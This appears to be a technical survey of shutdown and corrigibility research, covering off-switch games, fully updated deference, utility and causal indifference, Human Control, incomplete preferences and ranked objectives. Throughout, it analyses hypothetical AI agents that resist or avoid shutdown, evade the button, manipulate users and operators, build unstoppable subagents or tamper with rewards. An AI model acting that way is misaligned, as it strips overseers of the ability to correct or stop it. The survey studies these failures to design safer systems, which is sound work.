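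The robot takes the shutdown order into account but misinterprets it. It assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Because no value of θ in its formula would make shutting down the best choice, it can only interpret the order as one of those random picks.

This is consistent with Theorem 1 of the off-switch game, which holds for any belief about the action's value but guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the robot assigns some probability to harm. The faulty robot assigns none, so its incentive to defer, Δ, is 0 at best, and the chance of a slip makes it negative. The robot is still very unsure whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, because it would carry on in either case.

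The negative total depends on Carey's numbers. If the chance of a sign error were 5% instead of 10%, the human could expect to gain about 0.2, but the faulty robot would still ignore the shutdown order.

### Forcing the robot to obey

The obvious repair is to hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A sound robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky action and has to stop, for a payoff of 0. The average is 0.9. (A human who orders the risky action when θ is 0 can do better still and average 1.45.)

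This works until the robot finds a route that avoids the state where the human can give the order. By its own formula, the faulty robot gains less than 0.1 in expected payoff from such a route, because it values the risky action at 28 on average and expects an accidental shutdown order at most once in 300 times. But nothing outweighs this small gain, so the robot takes the detour, and the loss of 50 comes back.

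Carey tries two ways of changing the robot's payoffs so that it won't avoid the button. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but a sound robot receives the same reward and shuts down too, so the human gets nothing from either robot. The second is a simple version of utility indifference, in which a robot that shuts down receives whatever it expected to earn once it had reached the button. This makes the robot indifferent to a press when it is already at the button, but not to going there. It will go to the button and let the human stop it if avoiding the button would lower its payoff even slightly, but will avoid the button if doing so would raise its payoff slightly, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

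| Robot's design | What the faulty robot does | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Must obey, no detour | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Must obey, detour available | Avoids the button | Negative |
| Must obey, large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as does a sound robot | 0 |
| Must obey, indifference payment, detour slightly worse | Shuts down | 0.9 |
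| Must obey, indifference payment, detour slightly better | Avoids the button | Negative |

Designers could instead set the payment equal to what the robot would earn by avoiding shutdown. Carey objects that several of the robot's actions would then often tie for best. If the robot let the human break every tie, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

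### How small an error is enough

The sign error changes a single character of the formula but moves the value of the risky action from −50 to 54. Errors that keep the right sign do much less damage here. A robot that believed the formula was 2 − 40θ would underestimate the harm by 12 and still obey the shutdown order. It would resist only if it put the coefficient below 2, less than 4% of the true figure.

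Errors in the robot's model of the human can be more dangerous, because they accumulate as the robot learns. The robot in the earlier example assumes people make the drink they prefer nine times in ten. Suppose someone prefers coffee but makes tea 55 times in 100 because it is quicker. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds that they prefer tea by nine, and each cup of coffee divides them by nine. After 100 cups the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of tea. If the person now asks for coffee, the robot will treat the request as one more observation, far outweighed by the earlier ones.

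This robot started with an even prior that included the truth and updated it correctly by Bayes's rule. Its only mistake was to assume that people choose a drink purely by taste, and more data made it more certain of the wrong answer.

Carey mentions that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems. Suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, while the robot assumes 0.9. When the person gives up an immediate reward for one ten steps away, the robot infers a minimum value for the later reward that is 1.7 times the correct minimum. For a reward fifty steps away, the robot's figure is about 15 times the correct minimum.

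People's mistakes alone do not cause this kind of failure. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, points out that a value learner can do well with an irrational human if it knows exactly how that human is irrational. Freedman replies that it seems impossible to remove all error from a model of people without simulating human minds. She would prefer systems that tolerate such errors, perhaps by staying uncertain about which model of the human is correct.

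A system can also test its model against what the human does, as Milli and colleagues propose, but some errors don't affect its predictions. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. When the human chooses the good action every time, the robot predicts this perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action whenever it acts on its own. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

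Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on everything else in the system being correct. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that might contain mistakes. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The value learner would also need a small incentive to keep the module, and none to remove or damage it, even if its reward function or prior were wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. In his games, the hard-coded robot obeyed every order that reached it, which shows why the incentives are the hard part.

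### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots resist because they start with a wrong formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a value learner will stop deferring once it has learned what it can, whether or not its formula is wrong. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, presents the case for deference, then adds an option that the case omits.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical AI that considers it equally likely that people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts to make blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

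Suppose an AI thinks humans are equally likely to want the universe filled with red paperclips or yellow staples, and that the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. The AI can expect 50 whether it picks one product or makes half of each. Suppose also that humans left to themselves would achieve 60 by whichever standard is correct, because they are less capable but know what they want. The AI then does best by letting them switch it off.

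The argument becomes stronger with more possibilities. If ten products remained, a guess or an even mixture would be worth only 10, and the AI would defer to humans who could achieve 11. So the AI can prefer to let humans take over even if it regards them as much worse than itself at getting things done.

Yudkowsky's further option is to avoid the shutdown, find out which product is right, and then make it. If the investigation reduces the final payoff by 5, this option is worth 95, and the AI refuses to be turned off. The argument relies on four premises:

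- The AI can learn what it needs to know while it stays on.
- Once it has learned this, it expects to do better by its own standard than humans would without it.
- It can foresee this before it has finished learning.
- The standard it will end up with differs from what people want.

The first three premises give the AI a reason to resist, and the fourth is why resisting would be harmful.

#### Learning while switched on

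As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, a robot with sources of information other than the human's decision might disable its switch first and learn from those sources later. An AI that can watch people, read what they write or ask them questions has many such sources.

One could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more by observation. The Arbital article argues that this would undermine the case for deference. The AI expects humans to do well without it only because it believes that their behaviour depends on which standard is correct, and in that case it can learn the standard by watching them. Watching would reveal nothing if human behaviour were equally good by every remaining standard, but then a more capable AI could probably find a policy that was better by all of them.

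Giving the AI uncertainty that no observation could resolve would not help either. It would eventually see that it had nothing more to learn and would maximise the average of the utility functions it still considered possible, as the apprentice robot does after its demonstration. From then on it would behave exactly like an agent with a fixed utility function.

#### Acting on what it expects to learn

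The AI can resist shutdown before it finishes learning. In the paperclip example, it refuses to be turned off while it still thinks red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely, because it expects to find out which is right. The Arbital article adds that if programmers can predict that the AI will eventually want to run things without human interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too. A Bayesian should immediately take into account evidence whose effect it can foresee, just as someone certain that tomorrow's survey will show a house to be overpriced should already think it overpriced.

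The argument depends on the premise that the AI would outperform humans. If the AI expected to achieve only 55 after learning everything, while humans would achieve 60 without it, it would still let them switch it off. Value uncertainty therefore protects people less as AI systems become more capable.

#### Correcting the standard itself

If the AI's final standard matched what people want, its refusal to stop would do them no harm, and the programmers would have solved the larger problem of building an AI that they never need to stop. The Arbital article assumes they haven't solved it, because nobody knows how to write a rule that would reliably extract human values from all the evidence an AI could gather.

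Programmers who found a mistake in that rule would want to replace it. But the AI judges the replacement by its current rule, and a successor with a different rule would pursue something else. The AI therefore has the same reason to resist the replacement as an ordinary agent has to resist a change to its goal. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes such an agent as correctable at only one level, because people can correct its beliefs about its objective but not the way it forms those beliefs.

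To accept such a correction, the AI would have to believe that its conclusions about human values will be wrong even after accounting for all the evidence, including the shutdown attempt. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't reason this way, because after each observation they expect to do best by acting on their updated beliefs. Yudkowsky compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of them yields a corrigible agent.

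### Why the order carries no news

The argument seems to conflict with the theorem that a robot can never do better than to let a rational, informed human decide. If staying on to learn were worth 95 and shutting down 60, a human who shared the AI's payoff would tell it to make red paperclips instead of pressing the switch. For the AI to gain by ignoring the switch, either the human must be unable to express what they mean or the AI must think the human is making a mistake.

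Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows how limited communication can make a robot resist shutdown. Their robot plays the off-switch game for up to 100 rounds and can take either of two actions or do nothing in each round. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is harmful, but 99 rounds remain in which it could try the other one. If it thinks the other action is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 per round, staying on to propose that action has an expected value of about 248, while shutting down is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

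They fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off". A rational human says "wait" if the robot has something better to propose, so "off" now means that the robot has nothing better to propose and therefore no reason to stay on.

A larger vocabulary wouldn't help with the paperclip AI. Its programmers want neither paperclips nor staples, so they would say "off" even if they could say "wait". But every possibility the AI considers implies that it should stay on and make something. Like Carey's robot, it can't imagine any values that would make the order sensible, so it has to treat the order as a mistake. In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave gives a more ordinary example. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when they beg for chocolate, and may decide that they are biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

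A robot can also lose its reason to obey an order when its model is correct, because Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the running example, where the action is worth 10 or −20, a robot that puts the chance of harm at 0.001 will wait only if the human errs less than 0.2% of the time. Neth adds that even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

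A robot that has learned the right values stops deferring, but this does people little harm. Misspecification can cause harmful resistance even before the robot has fully updated, as in Carey's example, where the faulty robot is still undecided between two values of θ. Full updating matters because it means a designer cannot keep a misspecified robot safe by making it uncertain.

Freedman and Gleave also found milder failures. Their robots often disobey by pausing or gathering more information, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave think such behaviour might prevent the worst outcomes, and call for research on approximate corrigibility. This is reassuring about a robot that considers the human's true values possible, but not about Carey's faulty robot, which does exactly what the human told it not to do.

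### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 papers, restates the approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as three principles he first set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Astral Codex Ten published his replies to the argument about full updating, along with Yudkowsky's answers.

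#### A wide prior

Russell's main reply is that the paperclip AI has an absurd prior. It gives zero probability to everything except three bad possibilities, and no sensible designer would choose it. In his view, a machine should begin with a weak, broad prior and converge gradually on what people want.

Using Carey's numbers, suppose a robot has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, but gives θ = 1 a very low prior probability, and the human makes a mistake 1% of the time. A shutdown order is then about 300 times as likely if θ is 1 as if it is 0. The order will stop the robot if that prior was at least about 1 in 7,500, but no number of orders will stop it if the prior was zero.

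A wide prior can even allow for the sign error, if the robot is uncertain about its formula as well as about θ. A faulty robot would obey a single shutdown order if it gave the minus sign a probability of just 0.4%. A tenth of the robots in Carey's game are faulty, so a robot that knew this figure would have far more doubt than it needed to obey.

But the designer has to think of including that doubt. Carey objects that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the code representing this uncertainty may contain errors. A wide prior over tastes also doesn't help the robot that watched someone make tea, because it misinterpreted the person's behaviour. That robot would need a range of explanations for why people act as they do as well, but different combinations of taste and habit may fit the same behaviour equally well.

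Yudkowsky makes a different objection to Russell's reply. An AI stops exploring when collecting more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which may happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently state, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He supports this with general arguments about how hard it is to specify values, not a proof.

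#### Caution while learning

Russell also points out that an uncertain machine will act cautiously and ask permission, as it does in the off-switch game. The same applies when the action is simply to keep observing. The machine has a reason to ask first if observing might do harm, for instance because it is blocking a railway line, but Russell sees no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless.

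This is a good answer for a machine that will ask again before each later step. Yudkowsky worries about what happens when it no longer needs to ask. An AI that expects to reach that point has a reason to protect itself now, and it could use its period of observation to make itself impossible to switch off. Russell's rule would require it to ask permission for that too if it thought the human might have a good reason to refuse, but the paperclip AI sees no such reason.

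#### Preferences that change

People's preferences also change, so a machine may never be able to regard its learning as finished. The original game keeps θ fixed, but a designer could let it vary. Suppose a robot knew last week that an action was good, and now thinks there is a 1% chance that the human's preferences have since reversed. With the payoffs of the running example, Δ is 0.2 for a rational human, so the robot still has a weak incentive to wait. But it will wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time.

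Preferences that change also create a new risk. If the machine's payoff depends on the preferences people end up with, it can gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy, much as the 2015 system gains by drugging people. A machine that models preferences incorrectly will also be wrong about how they change.

#### A rule for learning values

Astral Codex Ten objects that value learning only moves the problem up a level, since designers must now write down the correct rule for inferring preferences. Russell replies that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. By the objection's reasoning, the algorithm would be no progress, because the programmer still has to write it correctly.

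Yudkowsky partly agrees. A rule that could learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress towards an AI with the right values. But designers can't check a claim about everything people value the way a programmer can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, which is why they want to be able to stop the machine.

Yudkowsky and Russell also disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine with current methods. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a system trained by deep learning pursue a goal defined by things in the outside world rather than by its own sensory data. Russell thinks this problem applies only to systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that programmers can specify directly.

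#### No need for obedience

Finally, Russell argues that a machine that is slightly wrong about human values would still be very useful. Suppose its prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one close enough that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. They would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves without help.

This is correct when the error is measured by its results. But Astral Codex Ten discusses a 0.1% error in the utility function itself, which can have very different results. Suppose people value 1,000 things equally and the machine leaves one out. If the total value is the sum of the separate values, neglecting that one loses at most 0.1%. If the values multiply, so that a world without breathable air is worth nothing however good it is otherwise, neglecting one can lose everything. Designers would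 need to know how the things people value combine before they could call an omission small.

Yudkowsky accepts that a machine that learned the right values wouldn't need to obey. He calls such a machine a sovereign and points out that it would still refuse to let anyone edit its learning rule. Gleave suggests in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that strict corrigibility may be neither attainable nor desirable, since nobody wants an assistant that asks for approval before every minor action. He would prefer a machine that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is accurate. If its uncertainty is inaccurate, the machine won't ask, and its designers will have to find the error before they turn it on.

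## Stronger definitions of human control and the designs that aim at them

Operators can't always find the error in a value learner before they turn it on. Carey concluded from his games that shutdown should work even if the rest of the system has errors. *Human Control*, which he wrote with Tom Everitt in 2023, gives a formal standard for keeping an agent under its user's control and checks earlier proposals against that standard.

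### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Their example is a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation and others would be better off without it. The bot first chooses how to steer the conversation, which may affect whether the user asks it to stop. It then chooses whether to comply or do something else, such as opening a new window and carrying on.

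Carey and Everitt treat every shutdown problem as a chain of this kind, in which the agent's first decision is followed by the human's request H, the agent's second decision, the shutdown S and the human's utility U. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. The model separates the second decision from S because an agent may try to shut down and fail, for instance if it has already created subagents that won't obey. It also allows any pattern of human requests, whereas the off-switch game assumes a rational or noisily rational human.

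An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set to "shut down" from outside, so the condition also covers orders that this particular human would never give.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent carry on has a lower expected utility than stopping it. The agent has to behave in a way that makes this certain.
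- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

Suppose half of the chatbot's users gain 1 from a long conversation, the other half lose 3, and stopping is worth 0. If the bot is honest and obedient, only the first half keep talking, and users gain 0.5 on average. If it ignores requests to stop, the average falls to −1. If it obeys but persuades the second half to stay, they never ask it to stop, and the average is again −1.

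Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the bot has become the only place where users keep their notes, so they lose 4 if it shuts down. Users who lose 3 by continuing to use it are now right not to ask it to stop. The bot is obedient and the users are vigilant, but the average is still −1.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives its user a non-negative expected utility. The proof divides the human's possible situations into two groups. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

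### The manipulation that remains

Shutdown instructability covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015. Because S includes subagents, obedience requires the whole system to stop. The shutdown mechanism must also work, because the request has to reach the system. The definition only partly covers the ban on manipulation. An agent can't avoid shutdown by deceiving its user or withholding information, since the user would then fail to ask for shutdown when they should. A threat that made shutdown harmful would violate caution.

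But the agent can still influence the user's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good to compensate. For example, Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant, because the definition allows a human to request shutdown more often than necessary.

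The 2015 criteria prohibit an agent from *attempting* to manipulate anyone, which concerns its intentions. The 2023 standard depends only on the agent's actions and their consequences. It is easier to test because nobody has to inspect the agent's internals, but an agent can pass with one user and fail with another who is easier to mislead.

### Stopping without being told

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent stops, even if no one asks it to, whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what the human knows. If it is also cautious, it benefits the human for the same reason as before.

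A chatbot can meet this standard while deceiving and disobeying every user. It could manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would then stop for exactly the users who are better off without it.

Shutdown alignment differs from real control if the users change their minds. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents would not obstruct them if their values were different. *Human Control* calls a policy non-obstructive under a given change in the human's values and behaviour if the human would still do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. If the chatbot's users came to care only about being obeyed, the bot that inverts their requests would give them −1, while shutting it down would give them 0, so shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction.

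Carey and Everitt prove that an agent satisfies obedience and vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant. To show that a non-obstructive agent must have both properties, they take an agent that disobeys in some situation, or a human who fails to ask when they should, and construct values for which that failure is arbitrarily harmful. Even a rare failure can therefore be disastrous for somebody, which is why the definition requires probability 1. The equivalence does not include caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable.

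A theorem gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned agent will obey the orders a vigilant human actually gives, though not necessarily every order they could give. The agent must be cautious, control its own shutdown, and not shut down every time. It must also remain uncertain enough that stopping could be the right choice whenever the human asks it to stop or might have failed to ask. A fully updated value learner no longer has this uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

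### Counterexamples to the earlier methods

An appendix to *Human Control* gives a small model in which utility indifference fails. An operator is equally likely to want an AI system to shut down or to carry on. The operator asks for what they want unless the system manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask for a shutdown they need. Each such failure lowers their utility by 4. Manipulation also raises the system's ordinary task reward.

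A utility-indifferent system chooses its first action to maximise the task reward, assuming that no shutdown order will come. It manipulates the operator because this helps with the task, then obeys whatever they say. Indifference doesn't prevent the manipulation, because it removes only the reward for avoiding a shutdown order. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

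Carey and Everitt describe safe interruptibility as a variant of indifference. They give no separate counterexample to it, but this one also applies. A safely interruptible agent must learn the policy that earns the most task reward, which here is to manipulate the operator. Similarly, if an unstoppable helper earned more reward than a stoppable one, the agent would have to learn to build the unstoppable one.

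The counterexample to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has an operator with three equally likely preferences and a robot with three matching actions. The operator reports their preference accurately unless the robot manipulates them, in which case they report the next preference on the list, or the first if theirs is the last. The robot can recover the true preference by undoing this shift, and it gains slightly by manipulating the operator first. But manipulation affects a second kind of operator differently. A robot that manipulates the operator while expecting the wrong kind misreads the report and gives the operator a utility of −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An honest robot that does what the operator asks gives both kinds 2/3.

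The same paper proposes maximising any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints. This method finds a policy that meets all three if one exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising actions that are hard to reverse.

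### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, answers the complaint that an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. As *Human Control* presents it, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no order)] + E[R_S | do(shutdown order)]

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S the shutdown reward. The agent plans for both cases but treats the order as something set from outside, whose probability it can't influence.

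In the building-site example, the loss of 1,000 from leaving out the machines' safe halt therefore no longer cancels out. It counts in full in the second term, so the agent adds the halt.

The mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails also becomes useless. Setting the button to "not pressed" from outside gives the agent no information about the coin, so the task is worth 5 with or without the arm.

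Carey and Everitt prove that a causally indifferent agent obeys shutdown instructions if an obedient policy exists and the penalty for not shutting down is large enough. Because shutdown includes subagents, the agent also avoids creating subagents that won't stop. Shutdown instructability also requires the agent to be cautious and keep the human vigilant, and the theorem assumes both.

That assumption is a serious limitation. The agent protects everything between the order and the shutdown, but has no reason to protect what leads up to the order, including the human's understanding of what the agent is doing. In the example of the manipulated operator, it makes the same choice as a utility-indifferent agent.

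### Holtman's corrigibility layer

Holtman addresses a different weakness, that an indifferent agent may not preserve the mechanism that makes it indifferent. His agent has a reason to protect its reward function because that function is part of the simulated world. A correction much like the one in utility indifference stops the agent from lobbying over when the button is pressed.

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly as if it were maximising its normal rewards before the button is pressed and its shutdown rewards afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent's best action always leaves the reward function intact, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent is running. Because of the first assumption, the proof doesn't cover a visitor who bribes the agent with free cars to drop the correction. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing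 the reward function raises the bribe needed from 6 cars to 5,006, but somebody could then extort cars from the agent by threatening to change the function. If the penalty were too large, the agent would also spend heavily on defences against meteorites that might change the function.

The correction alone doesn't make the agent prepare for a button press. In one run, the agent must give up one petrol car to keep the factory able to make electric cars. It refuses, because electric cars matter only after the press. Holtman therefore adds a penalty for any state in which an agent with the shutdown rewards could not achieve some minimum value. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. It also chooses to build a second assembly line that it can stop, whereas without the penalty it was indifferent between that and one it couldn't stop.

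This doesn't cover every subagent. The shutdown rewards count only finished petrol cars, so the agent has no incentive to build an off switch into a production line that makes petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to want helpers they can redirect, and assumes this is enough to meet the criterion for subagents.

The button also needs protection. The agent will disable or press it if doing so raises car production by even 1% for one step. One of his suggestions is to have a remote centre regularly send the agent signed permission to continue, and to treat silence as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, both of which would take resources away from making cars.

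The agent knows when the button will be pressed but plans as though it won't be. In one run, it spends the last step before the press improving a petrol line it will never use.

### No preference between a short life and a long one

All of these methods adjust payoffs so that being shut down is worth as much to the agent as continuing. Elliott Thornley's theorems help explain why this balance is so easily upset. The first shows that an agent with a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press. The second concerns how often agents will have such a preference.

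Suppose an agent wants to discover as many facts as possible, and its life may be short or long. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either case, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to the long life. It can therefore be indifferent between each long life and at most one short life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In each of those, it has a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

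A third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to do this. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it is shut down before or after a day on which it discovers nothing. It will then give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down before tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

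The second and third theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. An agent can lack a preference between two options without considering them equally good, in which case a small improvement to one need not create a preference. For example, many people have no preference between two very different careers, and an extra £100 a year in one of them wouldn't change that.

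As Thorstad states the condition, the agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. The fact-finding agent still prefers 5 facts to 4 in lives of the same length, but it has no preference between any short life and any long one. *The Veto Variable* points out that this doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about its goal, so the agent wouldn't lose the property by learning more about what people want.

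Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues tried to train such agents. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The reward function, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, discourages them from favouring one game length. The researchers measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, and neutrality by how evenly it chose between the available lengths. Trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

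A neutral agent is not necessarily obedient. If the game has two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent has no preference for the longer one, but half the time it still presses the button that delays shutdown, so designers would also need to make it stop when told to.

The agent also has no reason to protect its off switch. If a route that destroys the switch's cable earns an extra 0.1 reward, the agent prefers it to a route that leaves the cable intact when both lead to long lives. It has no preference between a long life and a short one, so none of its preferences count against destroying the cable. A chatbot with such preferences could also manipulate its users if this increased its reward in conversations of equal length.

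*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines this idea with assistance games. Each option pairs a choice about shutdown with a choice about the task, and the human's message includes a shutdown instruction and comparisons between tasks. The paper requires preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task to be independent of each other.

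### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off. A plan to shut down any system that becomes dangerously capable could fail, because by then the system may be able to prevent the shutdown. If its primary goal is to be turned off, that ability no longer threatens the plan.

An agent with this goal may be of little use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier agent, by Martin and colleagues, that receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it receives 0. It shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but stops it from doing any work. If it can't reach its own switch, it has an incentive to misbehave until somebody turns it off, as Soares and colleagues warned.

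### Ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states give positive rewards. An agent that expects any positive reward from carrying on will refuse to shut down, and it will tamper with its rewards if it can. If the only route to a valuable resource leads through a catastrophe, it will take that route.

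The proof applies to agents that maximise whatever reward they receive. Holtman's agent judges tampering by its current reward function, so it would have no incentive to tamper just to receive a higher reward afterwards.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
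2. Access to the switch: a penalty for any change in the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. If B is 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy the conditions. Acting without permission loses 2 × 313 = 626 on the first score. The agent could gain at most 404 for truthfulness, 201 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 625 in total, so acting without permission always lowers the weighted sum.

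Nayebi proves that in a single-step off-switch game, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It pursues the task within those limits. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this agent waits no matter how certain it is or how often the human errs. In the example where a human errs 40% of the time, it gets 3.2 instead of the 4 it could have had by acting. The main advantage of the design is that an agent with badly wrong beliefs would also wait.

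Two of the scores are weaker than their names suggest. The second penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, so the agent loses as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Once the agent has satisfied the higher scores, it chooses among true statements according to how the human's response will affect the task, so it can influence people by leaving things out.

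Obedience also doesn't ensure that the human benefits. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the human always says yes, a perfectly corrigible agent produces an outcome worth −2. Nayebi guarantees a benefit only by assuming vigilance and caution, and then applying Carey and Everitt's theorem. Carey and Everitt's standard makes the agent responsible for vigilance, whereas Nayebi's guarantee depends on the human for it.

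#### Errors and longer tasks

A real agent would have to learn its five scores and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in one step, the probability of acting without permission, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most Cε, where ε combines the planning error with four times the error in the learned total, and C depends on how far apart the weights are. With the weights above, C is about 11, so an ε of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 11%. The bound depends on the largest error over all possible histories. A model that is accurate on average could still be far off in a rare situation, and the theorem would give no protection there.

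The bounds are much weaker over many steps, because the agent may break a rule now for the sake of later rewards. Even in the best case, adjusting the weights can prevent this only if the discount factor is below 1/3, which means a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards to cover more patient agents, but doesn't prove that this works. The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.3 and ten steps, the bound includes a factor of about 73,000.

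The multi-step guarantee of benefit to the human is nearly vacuous because it requires the lowest expected task utility on any safe step to be at least B, the highest possible value. Even then, it leaves no room for error.

In the model, subagents obey because the action that creates them is defined to pass on all five scores. If an attacker has altered an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this with an agent that misbehaves only if a given program halts, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A verifier can instead simulate the agent over a limited number of steps and estimate how often it misbehaves. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate is below a quarter, so it would probably pass one that misbehaves in one run out of ten.

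### How the designs compare

*Corrigibility Transformation* claims to convert any goal into one that meets the first three and the last of the 2015 criteria, with an extension for subagents. It objects that the off-switch game requires an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. Every other design also depends on a difficult assumption. Causal indifference assumes that the human stays vigilant, Holtman's proof assumes that the reward function survives, and Nayebi's assumes that the agent has accurate scores.

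In the table, "proved" means there is a theorem under the conditions already described, "fails" means there is a counterexample, and "open" means the works discussed do not settle the question.

| Design | Obeys the order | Leaves the button alone | Keeps it working | Avoids manipulating the human | Passes obedience on to successors | Survives a wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Proved | Fails: coin and arm | Fails: building site | Fails: manipulated operator | Fails: building site | Proved for any task reward |
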